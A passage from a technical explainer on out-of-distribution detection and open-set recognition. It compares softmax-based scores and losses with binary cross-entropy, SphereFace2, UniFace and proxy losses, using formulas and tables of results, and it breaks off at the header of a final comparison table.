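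Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that logits also lose information that the embedding contains. A classifier gives small weights to features that do not help distinguish the known classes, even if those features would reveal that an object is new. Their method uses the features both before and after multiplication by the class weights. Removing either set of features worsened its performance, and the full method outperformed earlier ones on several architectures.

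### Luck in the random seed

A cross-entropy network's ability to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones can also vary by chance. A number called the seed determines the network's random initial weights and the random order of its training examples. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with five seeds for each of several losses. They measured how well the entropy of the softmax shares, which is high when the shares are even, separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. The table gives mean AUROCs and standard deviations across seeds.

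| Training loss | Against SVHN | Against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.884 ± 0.034 | 0.862 ± 0.005 |
| Focal loss | 0.876 ± 0.032 | 0.864 ± 0.006 |
| Brier loss | 0.938 ± 0.005 | 0.868 ± 0.002 |
| Generative cross-entropy | 0.949 ± 0.013 | 0.872 ± 0.001 |

Results from cross-entropy training varied about seven times as much between runs on house numbers as on CIFAR-100. Zhan and colleagues report that in some runs the network confidently labeled digits that looked like none of its classes, which removed most of the difference in entropy between those digits and familiar inputs. This fits the idea that low scores for unfamiliar inputs are a by-product of training, since the training loss can be equally low whether or not a run produces them.

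Their new loss divides each example's share for its true class by the sum of the shares that all examples in the same batch give to that class:

$$L_i = -\log \frac{p_{y_i}(x_i)}{\sum_{j} p_{y_i}(x_j)}$$

Giving a class a high share on every example does not lower a network's loss, because the denominator rises too. The paper credits this with suppressing the bad runs, since an unfamiliar input would be unlikely to get a confident score relative to the rest of a batch. This explanation is incomplete, because no house numbers enter a training batch and the finished network scores each image on its own. Something learned from the training images must carry over to the house numbers, and the formula does not explain why.

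Generative cross-entropy and the Brier loss (the squared error of the softmax shares) depend only on softmax shares. Like cross-entropy, they therefore do not change when the same constant is added to all of an input's scores, so neither determines the overall level of those scores. A change of loss can evidently improve detection by several points without determining that level. Results also vary enough across seeds that an apparent improvement of that size could easily be luck if each loss is run only once.

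### Scores computed after training

A detector can reject inputs using a "post-hoc" score instead of the network's raw output. Researchers have proposed many such scores, which a detector computes from a finished network without retraining it. The oldest common choice, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the maximum softmax probability. The maximum logit is the largest output before the softmax. The energy score is the negative of the log-sum-exp of the logits, so low energy suggests a familiar input. The table applies these scores to the five invented recordings from earlier and to a sixth. It shows the log-sum-exp instead of the energy, so that a higher score always means a more familiar input.

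| Recording | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from A | 9, 7, 5 | 0.87 | 9 | 9.14 |
| 2, from B | 2, 4, 1 | 0.84 | 4 | 4.17 |
| 3, from C | 0, 1, 3 | 0.84 | 3 | 3.17 |
| 4, unseen generator | 6, 5, 4 | 0.67 | 6 | 6.41 |
| 5, unseen generator | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | 2 | 2.68 |
| 6, unseen generator | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87 | 2 | 2.14 |

The maximum logit and the log-sum-exp keep the score level. The maximum softmax probability discards it because of shift invariance, as do entropy and the gap between the two highest logits. The scores are closely related:

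$$\log p_{\max} = s_{\max} - \log \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

*VOLTA* (2026) describes the log of the softmax confidence as a special case of the energy score, with the logits shifted by their maximum. The maximum logit and the log-sum-exp therefore differ by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is about 2.3 for ten classes. When logits vary by much more than that between inputs, these two scores will usually rank the inputs in much the same order.

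The maximum logit keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, but this helps only if the level differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. On the first five recordings, the softmax probability separates known from unseen generators perfectly and the maximum logit does not. The sixth recording has the same softmax probability as the first, but its maximum logit is lower than that of every known recording. Under the weak-feature account, we should expect real unfamiliar inputs to often resemble the sixth recording.

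A nearest-neighbour detector stores the embeddings of the training inputs and measures the distance from a new embedding to, say, the tenth closest stored one. This distance doesn't depend on the class vectors, so adding the same vector to all of them doesn't change it. It does depend on the length of the new embedding, unless the system first scales every embedding to length one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) also describes a version that compares whole lists of logits, which retains their overall level. If the top logits grow without limit along Hein and colleagues' rays, the embeddings must grow too and move away from every stored example, so a detector using unscaled embeddings would easily catch inputs far out along those rays.

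### How the scores compare

Scores that keep the overall level of the logits, such as the maximum logit and the energy score, often do better than the softmax probability on ordinary image classifiers. Vaze and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.936 for the maximum logit and 0.901 for the softmax probability on CIFAR-10, but the gap was much smaller on Tiny ImageNet, at 0.830 and 0.827. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six sets of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the softmax probability let through 50% of the unfamiliar ones and the energy score 27%. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) also found the energy score better than the softmax probability when both were computed from the same network, trained on photographs of plant diseases.

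Using logits instead of softmax does not always help. When Vaze and colleagues switched one Tiny ImageNet network from softmax to logits, AUROC rose from 68.9% to 69.6%, but a combined measure that also requires the right class for accepted images fell from 51.4% to 50.7%. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a softmax score generally separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the maximum logit. That score, called maximum concept matching, comes from work on models that match images with text and use cosines as scores. Softmax may do better there because the level of these cosines can shift from input to input for reasons unrelated to familiarity, and softmax discards that level.

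Distance-based scores can also be misleading in high-dimensional spaces, where a few training points can become the nearest neighbours of many inputs. *CORE* (2026) notes that this can make unfamiliar inputs appear close to a known class. *BootOOD* (2025) concludes from large benchmarks that many kinds of post-hoc scores stop improving when the unfamiliar inputs resemble known classes. *SABRE* (2026) treats the choice of detector as a problem in itself and questions the common assumption that a detector will do as well in use as it does on a benchmark.

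Some of the disagreement may also come from the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the supposedly unknown inputs included a class from the training data, so recognising that class as familiar counted as an error. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911. No score in this group is clearly best for every model and kind of input.

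### The threshold still needs data

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. A maximum logit of 5 may be high for one network and low for another, and a distance of 5 is meaningful only relative to the distances between familiar inputs. Wei and colleagues describe the usual practice, which is to choose a threshold that accepts a fixed proportion of familiar inputs, often 95%.

Setting a threshold on known inputs controls how often the system rejects familiar inputs, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones. Using softmax probability as the score, Wei and colleagues' cross-entropy classifier accepted 33% of images from one set of scenes and 64% of images of textures, at thresholds that accepted 95% of known images. Estimating how often a system will accept unfamiliar inputs requires examples of the ones it will meet. A threshold may also accept 95% of known inputs overall but far fewer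 from some classes. *GHOST*, an open-set method, addresses large differences of this kind. It models the embeddings of each class separately and standardises the logits to reduce the influence of embedding length, but it also needs data to estimate the statistics it uses.

### Normalising the logits during training

Wei and colleagues also changed the training loss. Scaling up the logits lowers the cross-entropy loss on correctly classified inputs, so training keeps increasing the norm of the logit vector (the square root of the sum of the squared logits). In their CIFAR-10 network, the norm also grew for unfamiliar images. The average norm ended at 12.8 for CIFAR-10 and 10.9 for SVHN, and at such norms the softmax probability is often close to one for both.

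Their remedy, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their length before applying softmax cross-entropy:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_y / (\tau \lVert s \rVert)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k / (\tau \lVert s \rVert)}}$$

The constant *τ* is a temperature, set to 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Without it (*τ* = 1), the loss with ten classes could not fall below about 1.4. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), which builds on the method, describes the division as a projection onto a sphere. The network can then reduce the loss only by changing the logits' relative sizes.

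The division applies only during training. At test time, the detector computes the softmax from the undivided logits, so their length affects the score again. That length averaged 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for SVHN images, a ratio of about 3, compared with 1.2 for cross-entropy. Most SVHN images got a top probability of around 0.1, which is what an equal split among the ten classes would give.

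LogitNorm reduced the proportion of SVHN images that passed the 95% threshold from 50% to 8%, and the average over all six unfamiliar sets from 50% to 16%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the average fell from 80% to 58% with almost no change in accuracy (75.1% against 75.2%), but the proportion for photographs of places barely fell, from 81% to 80%. The six sets contain textures, digits and scenes, so the results provide little evidence about unseen classes that closely resemble known ones. LogitNorm also reversed the order of the scores on CIFAR-10, where 16% of the unfamiliar images now passed using the softmax probability and 19% using the energy score.

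Shortening the logits alone did not have this effect. When Wei and colleagues instead trained with ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on logit length, the averages fell to 1.90 for familiar images and 1.74 for unfamiliar ones, and 58% of the unfamiliar images passed, more than without the penalty. Short logits also make LogitNorm's raw probabilities far too low. On CIFAR-10, its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 67 percentage points, compared with 3 for cross-entropy. Temperature scaling reduced both gaps to below one point.

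LogitNorm gives up shift invariance. The logits 9, 7 and 5 have a length of 12.4, and the logits 2, 0 and −2 have one of 2.8. The gaps are the same in both sets, but dividing by the smaller length leaves larger gaps in the second. With *τ* = 0.04 and the first class as the right one, the loss is 0.018 for the first set and about 0.00000002 for the second. For correctly classified inputs, shifting the logits to average zero therefore lowers the loss.

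But multiplying all of an input's logits by the same positive number now leaves the loss unchanged. Logits of 2, 0 and −2 give the same loss as logits of 0.2, 0 and −0.2, although the top softmax probability at test time is 0.87 for the first set and 0.40 for the second. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the first and reject the second, even if both came from correctly classified training inputs. The familiar images in these experiments had longer logit vectors than the unfamiliar ones, but the loss does not require a familiar input's logit vector to have any particular length.

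## Losses that judge each class separately

LogitNorm still compares an input's scores only with one another. A decoupled loss instead compares each score with a fixed point and puts the positive score and the negative scores in separate terms. The simplest decoupled loss is binary cross-entropy, which turns a choice among *K* classes into *K* yes-or-no questions, such as whether the recording came from A.

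Each question uses the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 at zero:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Write *s*<sub>*k*</sub> for the inner product of the embedding with the vector of class *k*, and *b* for a bias that the network usually learns. The model's probability that the input belongs to class *k* is *σ*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub> − *b*). (Subtracting the bias, where earlier formulas added it, makes it easier to read as a threshold.) The loss adds up minus the logarithm of the probability of each correct answer:

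$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,b - s_y}\right) + \sum_{k \neq y} \log\left(1 + e^{\,s_k - b}\right)$$

The first term is small when the positive score is well above *b*, and each of the other terms is small when its negative score is well below *b*. Some versions give each class its own bias.

### Gradients that no longer cancel

The gradients of this loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_y} = \sigma(s_y - b) - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \sigma(s_k - b) \quad \text{for every wrong class } k$$

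Each of these gradients depends on only one score and the bias, whereas a softmax share depends on all of an input's scores. The gradients also no longer sum to zero. Take the recording with logits 4, 3 and 0 again, suppose it came from B, and set *b* to 0. The gradients are 0.98, −0.05 and 0.5, compared with 0.72, −0.73 and 0.01 under softmax. A step of size 1 changes the scores to 3.02, 3.05 and −0.5, which lowers their average from 2.33 to 1.86, whereas the softmax step left the average unchanged.

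Binary cross-entropy also lacks shift invariance. The recordings from A with scores of 9, 2, 1 and −1, −8, −9 had the same softmax loss of 0.00125, but their binary cross-entropy losses are 3.44 and 1.31. For scores with these gaps, the loss is lowest at 3.34, −3.66 and −4.66, where it is 0.07, so training pulls both recordings towards the same level.

The push on a negative score now fades when that score is far below the bias, regardless of the positive score's lead. The figures below are for two classes, again with *b* = 0.

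| Positive score | Negative score | Downward push, softmax | Downward push, binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.000045 | 0.88 |
| 110 | 100 | 0.000045 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.000045 | 0.0067 |

In the earlier example of a recording with scores of 17, 7 and 5, lowering the 7 to 3 takes about 190 million steps with softmax and about four steps with binary cross-entropy.

The obvious target for an input that belongs to no class is now "no" to every question. As Wen, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *SphereFace2*, a paper on face recognition, such inputs can serve as negative examples in training, whereas a softmax classifier cannot use them. If all three scores are −5, each binary probability is 0.007, while softmax would give each class a third. But ordinary training data contain no inputs from outside the classes, so low scores for Veena would again depend on how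 the network generalises.

### The same geometry with a different bias

Before Li and colleagues compared the two losses, other researchers had proved that, in the idealised setting described earlier, minimising cross-entropy spreads the class vectors as far apart as possible and makes all embeddings of a class coincide and point along their class vector. This arrangement is called neural collapse. Li and colleagues proved that minimising binary cross-entropy produces the same arrangement, so in this setting the directions of the vectors give no reason to prefer either loss.

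The losses differ in the bias. Under cross-entropy, a bias shared by all classes is a shift, so every value is equally good unless a penalty pulls it to zero. Binary cross-entropy has exactly one best value. Without a penalty on the bias, it satisfies

$$\sigma(b - s_{\text{pos}}) = (K - 1)\,\sigma(s_{\text{neg}} - b)$$

where *s*<sub>pos</sub> and *s*<sub>neg</sub> are the positive and negative scores, which at the minimum are the same for all inputs. The left side is the upward push on the positive score, and the right side is the combined downward push on the *K* − 1 negative scores.

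To test this, Li and colleagues trained networks on the MNIST digits with average starting biases from 0 to 10 and no penalty on the bias. They used two optimisers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdamW. The table shows average scores before the bias is subtracted.

| Loss and optimiser | Starting bias | Final bias | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, SGD | 0 | −0.02 | 5.66 | −0.63 |
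| Cross-entropy, SGD | 10 | 9.98 | 5.64 | −0.63 |
| Binary, AdamW | 0 | 5.24 | 9.31 | −1.03 |
| Binary, AdamW | 10 | 5.24 | 9.31 | −1.04 |
| Binary, SGD | 0 | 3.08 | 7.17 | −2.82 |
| Binary, SGD | 10 | 7.49 | 11.52 | 0.78 |

With cross-entropy, the bias stayed at its initial value and had no effect on the scores. With binary cross-entropy and AdamW, it reached 5.24 from every initial value. At 5.24, the two sides of the equation are 0.0168 and 0.0169, so the measured scores fit the theory closely.

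SGD did not find the single optimum. The binary loss depends only on the difference between score and bias, so if a network raises both equally, only the penalty on its weights changes. That penalty is weak, which probably explains why the starting point still mattered after 100 passes through the data. The threshold was still usable, because in all four binary rows the positive scores ended about 4 above the bias and the negative scores about 6 or 7 below it.

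The shared geometry also has a drawback for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. In the AdamW rows, the one positive score and nine negative scores still sum to about zero, as they do with cross-entropy. If the class vectors also sum to zero, an unfamiliar input's top score again measures only how far it exceeds that input's average score. The binary loss does add a threshold, which training ties to the scores of all familiar inputs.

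### Uniform accuracy

Uniform accuracy, which Li and colleagues reported in the ImageNet test described earlier, is the highest share of inputs for which one common threshold separates the right class from all the wrong ones. It would equal ordinary accuracy if every input could have its own threshold. Allowing one threshold per true class gives a figure between the two.

The ImageNet experiments started from a ResNet50 trained for 90 epochs with softmax cross-entropy and fine-tuned it for another 30 epochs with each loss.

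| Training | Ordinary accuracy | One threshold per class | One threshold overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.80% | 46.32% | 38.47% |
| 30 more epochs of cross-entropy | 76.74% | 45.51% | 34.48% |
| 30 epochs of binary cross-entropy | 77.12% | 69.56% | 66.92% |

More cross-entropy training improved the ranking but made the common threshold work less well. Uniform accuracy was nearly twice as high with binary cross-entropy as with cross-entropy, while ordinary accuracy was only 0.4 points higher. Using a separate threshold for each class raised the cross-entropy model's uniform accuracy by only 11 points, so much of the mismatch is between images of the same class. The best common threshold for the binary model was −0.4, close to the zero point built into its loss. For the cross-entropy model, whose loss has no such point, it was 12.1.

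These figures come from familiar classes, and the evaluation picks the threshold on the same images it scores. They therefore show how well the binary loss aligns scores across known inputs, but not whether the scores of unseen classes fall below the threshold. Both models also started from the same softmax-trained network, so the figures don't show the effect of training with binary cross-entropy from scratch on ImageNet.

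Li and colleagues trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three architectures, two optimisers and two kinds of image augmentation. Binary cross-entropy had the higher uniform accuracy in all 24 comparisons, but the gap depended heavily on the training recipe. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 63.3% against 43.2% with SGD and simple crops and flips, and 70.0% against 64.4% with AdamW and augmentation that also blends training images.

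The advantage is not universal. In a separate experiment without augmentation, ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 with AdamW reached almost perfect uniform accuracy on the training images under both losses. On test images, the binary model had higher ordinary accuracy (60.5% against 56.6%) but lower uniform accuracy (43.0% against 47.3%). Li and colleagues call the generalisation of uniform accuracy an unresolved issue. They also found that on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, plain binary cross-entropy reduced a DenseNet161's ordinary accuracy from 83.9% to 77.7% and its uniform accuracy from 73.7% to 72.8%. Using scaled cosines instead of logits removed both drops and put the binary version ahead.

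### How much the multiplier matters

When the scores are cosines, the difference between the two losses depends partly on the multiplier. Li and colleagues trained ResNet50 on ImageNet with multipliers from 1 to 512. At a multiplier of 8, uniform accuracy was 63.5% with softmax cross-entropy and 66.4% with binary cross-entropy. At 96, it was 39.5% with softmax and 68.5% with binary cross-entropy. Softmax training constrains the score level more when the multiplier is small. With 1,000 classes and a multiplier of 8, an input with a positive cosine of 1 and negative cosines of 0 still has a loss of 0.29, so training keeps widening the gap. But softmax had its best ordinary accuracy, 77.4%, at a multiplier of 48, so a developer who tunes for ordinary accuracy will tend to choose a setting with poor uniform accuracy.

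Binary cross-entropy is fussier about the multiplier in other ways. With a multiplier *γ*, the scores can span at most 2*γ*. Li and colleagues prove that, if training drives every positive score to the top of this range and every negative score to the bottom, the learned bias separates them provided that

$$K < \frac{e^{2\gamma} + 3}{2}$$

For 1,000 classes, *γ* must exceed about 3.8. If it is smaller, the many negative terms outweigh the positive one and push the bias above the highest possible score. In the experiments, accuracy was no better than guessing at multipliers of 1 and 2, then rose from 8% at 3 to 73% at 6. Between 32 and 192, the binary loss beat softmax slightly on ordinary accuracy and by more than 20 points on uniform accuracy. At 208 and above, the loss exceeded the computer's number range.

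### One classifier per person

Face recognition researchers wanted a common threshold because face verification systems use one to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The system compares the cosine of the two photographs' embeddings with the threshold, and the person is usually absent from the training data. Yet developers commonly train the network as a softmax classifier with one class per person in the training set, then discard the class vectors.

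*UniFace* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2023) explains the mismatch by arranging cosines in a matrix, with a row for each photograph and a column for each person. Here is an invented example.

| Photograph | Cosine with Ana's vector | Cosine with Ben's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Of Ana | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Of Ben | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Softmax compares scores within each row, and both photographs score highest for the right person. A common threshold must also separate the scores within each column. Ben's photograph is closer to Ana's vector than Ana's own photograph is, so any threshold that accepts Ana's photograph also accepts Ben's as Ana. A binary loss with a single bias compares every cell with the same value. *Global Cross-Entropy Loss for Deep Face Recognition* similarly distinguishes "in-sample" similarities, which belong to the photograph under consideration, from "out-sample" similarities, which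 belong to photographs of other people.

SphereFace2 trains one binary classifier per person. Wen and colleagues used 3.1 million photographs of about 8,600 people, so each photograph adds one positive term and about 8,600 negative terms to the loss. At the start of training, all cosines are close to zero. With a bias of zero, every term then has a gradient of about the same size, and the negative terms together outweigh the positive one by a factor of about 8,600. The simplest version of the loss failed to converge.

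Their remedy gives the positive term a weight *λ* and each negative term a weight 1 − *λ*. With *c* for cosines, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\lambda}{r}\log\left(1 + e^{\,b - r(c_y - m)}\right) + \frac{1-\lambda}{r}\sum_{k \neq y}\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(c_k + m) - b}\right)$$

The multiplier *r* concentrates training on scores on the wrong side of the threshold. The absolute margin *m* requires positive cosines to exceed *b*/*r* by at least *m* and negative cosines to fall below it by at least *m*. The final version also stretches the range in which most cosines lie. Wen and colleagues added these parts one at a time and measured accuracy on pairs of photographs from four test sets, where guessing gives 50%.

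| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Binary, *λ* = (*K* − 1)/*K* | 74.5% |
| Binary, *λ* tuned | 78.0% |
| With multiplier | 89.7% |
| With multiplier and margin | 93.9% |
| With multiplier, margin and stretched cosines | 94.3% |
| Plain softmax | 89.1% |
| CosFace (softmax with a margin) | 93.9% |
| ArcFace (softmax with a margin) | 94.0% |

The loss in the first row is weighted so that the positive and negative terms are equal in total. It did poorly, so decoupling alone did not improve results. The binary loss needed a multiplier to match plain softmax and a margin to match softmax with a margin.

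Once the loss has a multiplier and a learned bias, the exact weight *λ* matters little. Varying it from 0.5 to 0.9 changed accuracy by at most 0.25 points, probably because the bias does much of the balancing between positive and negative terms. Wen and colleagues choose the bias's starting value so that the positive and negative gradients on it cancel. With 8,600 people, *λ* = 0.7, no margin and all cosines at zero, that value is 8.2. Each negative term's gradient then has a size of only 0.00027 before weighting, and their weighted sum equals the positive term's 0.7. With *r* = 30, the threshold starts at a cosine of about 0.27.

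SphereFace2's advantage is clearer in tests with strict thresholds. Wen and colleagues used three measures on IJB-C, a benchmark with 3,531 people. Verification is the share of matching pairs accepted at a threshold that also accepts one in 100,000 non-matching pairs. Open-set identification is the share of people correctly identified at a threshold that gives a false match for 1% of the people who are not in the database. Rank-1 is how often the right person comes first, with no threshold.

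| Loss | Verification | Open-set identification | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 86.1% | 83.2% | 94.8% |
| CosFace | 85.1% | 80.9% | 94.3% |
| ArcFace | 86.1% | 82.2% | 94.7% |
| SphereFace2 | 89.0% | 85.7% | 94.7% |

The three losses compared with SphereFace2 are softmax losses with margins. SphereFace2 ranks people about as well as they do but accepts more genuine matches at the same false-match rate, as expected if it mainly affects score levels. On MegaFace, with a million distractor photographs, it also ranked better, at 89.8% against 87.9% for ArcFace. The stretched cosines alone don't explain the difference. In a smaller experiment on a related benchmark, adding them to ArcFace raised verification performance by less than a point, and adding them to CosFace lowered it by almost four.

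These tests involve people the network has never seen, so they are closer to open-set recognition than a test of uniform accuracy on ImageNet. But the systems compare photographs with each other, without using the trained class vectors. A classifier that must reject Veena compares a new recording with its trained class vectors, so good face verification does not guarantee that those scores will be low.

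### Where the threshold comes from

Zhou and colleagues arrived at nearly the same loss from the opposite direction, starting with softmax cross-entropy. Suppose that some cosine threshold *t* separates all positive scores from all negative ones, and that the multiplier is *s*. Replacing some of the scores in the softmax formula with *t* can then only increase the loss. The result is an upper bound that consists of a constant and one sigmoid term per class, all with the same bias:

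$$b = s\,t + \log(K - 1)$$

The logarithm comes from the number of wrong classes. With 10,000 people and a multiplier of 64, it puts the bias 0.14 above *t* on the cosine scale. In practice, the learned bias can be a good threshold even without subtracting the logarithm. In the ImageNet experiments of Li and colleagues, a model with scaled cosines learned a bias of 9.35, and the best common threshold was 9.15. Subtracting log 999, about 6.9, would have given a threshold of 2.4.

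A single bias suits face recognition because a bias learned for one person in the training set is no use for a stranger. SphereFace2 and UniFace therefore share one bias among all classes. On ImageNet, where training and testing use the same classes, a ResNet50 with ordinary logits performed almost the same with one learned bias (67.2% uniform accuracy) as with a thousand (66.9%).

UniFace also handles the imbalance differently. It reduces the weight of the negative terms and can leave out a random share of them at each step, which matters when a training set contains up to two million people. It applies the margin only to the positive term. When Zhou and colleagues submitted the paper in March 2023, UniFace had the best result on the multi-racial test in the academic track of a public face recognition challenge. *UniTSFace* (2023) goes further by applying a learned common threshold to pairs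 of photographs during training, which is the comparison a verification system makes in use.

### From faces to voices

In *Exploring Binary Classification Loss for Speaker Verification* (2023), Han, Chen and Qian applied SphereFace2 to voices. They trained a network on about 1.1 million recordings of 5,994 speakers, then tested whether it could tell if two recordings came from the same person, using speakers it had not been trained on. Their main measure was the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

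Most of the results include two corrections applied after training. One, score normalisation, adjusts each score using the recordings' typical scores against other speakers. An experiment on wrong labels omits both corrections, and its figures for clean data allow the losses to be compared with and without them. AAM-softmax is the speaker-verification name for the ArcFace loss. The test sets are ordered from easiest to hardest.

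| Test set | AAM-softmax, corrected | SphereFace2, corrected | AAM-softmax, uncorrected | SphereFace2, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vox-O | 0.86% | 0.88% | 1.06% | 1.03% |
| Vox-H | 1.77% | 1.73% | 2.09% | 1.91% |
| VoxSRC21 | 3.45% | 3.07% | 4.07% | 3.37% |

With the corrections, SphereFace2 was slightly worse on the easiest set and clearly better only on the hardest. Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Without the corrections, SphereFace2 was better on all three sets, and its lead on VoxSRC21 grew from 0.38 to 0.70 points. The benefits of score normalisation and the decoupled loss probably overlap, since both make scores from different recordings more comparable.

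SphereFace2 also coped better with wrong labels. When Han and colleagues changed the labels of 30% of the training recordings, the error rate on Vox-O rose to 2.01% with AAM-softmax and 1.64% with SphereFace2. They attribute the difference to SphereFace2's weaker supervision. Softmax forces the score with the labelled speaker above the scores with all others, even when the label is wrong, whereas in the binary loss a wrong label makes only two of the 5,994 yes-or-no answers wrong. The multiplier again had to be chosen carefully, since training failed at 40 but worked at 24 and 32.

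## Proxy losses and where they put the margin

SphereFace2 gives each class a learned vector, adds a margin, and puts positive and negative scores in separate terms. Many popular losses also have learned class vectors, and some have a margin, but they compare an input's scores only with one another. For several of them, as for plain softmax cross-entropy, adding the same amount to all of an input's scores doesn't change the loss. Proxy-Anchor, a loss from image search, ties scores to a fixed level. With many classes, however, it requires negative scores lower than are possible when embeddings are close to their own class vectors.

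### Proxies without a margin

Metric learning trains a network to give inputs of the same class similar embeddings. Older methods compare training inputs directly, often in triplets: an anchor, a second input of the same class and a third of another class. The number of triplets grows with the cube of the number of inputs, and most contribute little to training. *No Fuss Distance Metric Learning using Proxies* (Movshovitz-Attias, Toshev and colleagues, 2017) replaces the second and third inputs with proxies, which are learned vectors that usually stand for one class each. In the paper's illustration, a few points that form 48 triplets need only 8 comparisons with proxies.

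The justification for using proxies is that they mostly preserve the order of distances from an anchor. If every input lies within a distance *ε* of its proxy, swapping the second and third inputs for their proxies changes the difference between their distances from the anchor by at most 2*ε*. The nearer one therefore stays nearer if the original distances differ by more than 2*ε*. This argument doesn't require a given distance to mean the same thing for two different anchors.

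Their loss, Proxy-NCA, uses squared distances between embeddings and proxies. For vectors of length one, a squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the loss can also be written with cosines. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Anchor Loss for Deep Metric Learning*, give this version, which ignores the factor of two:

$$L = -s_y + \log \sum_{k \neq y} e^{s_k}$$

Proxy-NCA differs from softmax cross-entropy only in leaving the true class out of the sum. The gradient on the positive score is always −1. The gradient on each negative score is its softmax share among the negatives. These shares sum to one, so all the gradients sum to zero, as they do in cross-entropy. For a recording from A with a cosine of 0.8 to A's proxy and cosines of 0.6 and 0 to the other two, the gradients are −1, 0.65 and 0.35. Adding 0.1 to all three cosines changes neither the loss nor the gradients.

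Another drawback of the constant pull on the positive score, as Kim and colleagues point out, is that it is the same for easy and difficult inputs. An input already close to its proxy is therefore pulled as strongly as one far away.

*ProxyNCA++* (Teh, DeVries and Taylor, 2020) puts the true class back into the sum and divides the distances by a temperature of 1/9. On unit vectors, this is softmax cross-entropy on cosines with a multiplier of 18. Together with several other changes, including a higher learning rate for the proxies and a different way of pooling image features, this raised recall at 1 by an average of 22.9 percentage points on four image-search datasets whose test classes did not occur in training. A model can evidently become much better at ranking images of new classes even though its loss does not fix the level of its scores.

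### A margin between scores

A relative margin requires the positive score to beat the negative scores by a set amount. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, subtract this amount from the positive cosine before applying softmax. With *c* for cosines, *γ* for the multiplier and *m* for the margin, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\gamma (c_y - m)}}{e^{\gamma (c_y - m)} + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{\gamma c_k}}$$

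Here *γ* is 64 and the margin *m* is 0.35. The margin widens the gap that training aims for, but the loss is still shift invariant, so it does not determine where on the scale the gap should be.

*Circle Loss* (Sun, Cheng et al.) illustrates the problem with two pairs of scores. One input has a positive score of 0.5 and a negative score of 0.2, and another has 0.7 and 0.4. Both gaps are 0.3, but the second input's negative score is only 0.1 below the first input's positive score. If the second input's scores were both 0.2 higher, its negative score would exceed the first input's positive score, and no single threshold could separate positive from negative scores for both inputs.

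A large enough relative margin could determine the absolute level of the scores, because cosines cannot exceed 1. Wang and colleagues show that the largest possible margin for *C* classes is *C*/(*C* − 1), provided that the embeddings have at least *C* − 1 dimensions. Reaching it requires every positive score to be 1 and every negative score to be −1/(*C* − 1). In practice, training failed to converge with margins above 0.45. With a margin of 0.35, the range of the cosine alone would allow positive scores anywhere from −0.65 to 1. Li and colleagues accordingly count softmax losses with margins among those that do not learn a common threshold.

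Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, prove a more exact version of this contrast for models that match images with captions. When the multiplier and, for the sigmoid loss, a bias are learned in training, the softmax loss can approach zero whenever each image has its own threshold that separates the right caption from the wrong ones, while the sigmoid loss, which is binary cross-entropy on image–caption pairs, can do so only if one threshold works for all pairs.

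### Margins that depend on the level

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) adds a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°, to the angle *θ* between an input and its own class vector. In the CosFace formula, cos(*θ* + 0.5) then replaces *c*<sub>*y*</sub> − *m*, and the softmax multiplier is 64.

ArcFace's fixed angular margin subtracts 0.48 from the positive cosine at 90°, 0.35 at 30° and 0.12 at 0°. A high positive score therefore needs a smaller lead over the negative scores than a low one does, so the loss depends on the score level. But the gradient on a negative score is still set by its softmax probability, so negative scores have no fixed target.

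Circle loss sets a target for both kinds of score. With a margin of 0.25, which Sun and colleagues use for face recognition, positive scores should be above 0.75 and negative scores below 0.25. For an input with one proxy per class, the loss is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{\gamma a_k (c_k - m)} \; e^{-\gamma a_y (c_y - 1 + m)}\Big)$$

The weights are *a*<sub>*k*</sub> = *c*<sub>*k*</sub> + *m* for a negative score and *a*<sub>*y*</sub> = 1 + *m* − *c*<sub>*y*</sub> for the positive one. If either formula gives a value below zero, that weight is set to zero. Scores farther from their ideal values get larger weights.

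The next table compares the losses on three inputs, each with one negative score and a gap of 0.4. The settings are those given above, with a multiplier of 256 for Circle loss.

| Positive score | Negative score | Proxy-NCA | CosFace | ArcFace | Circle loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
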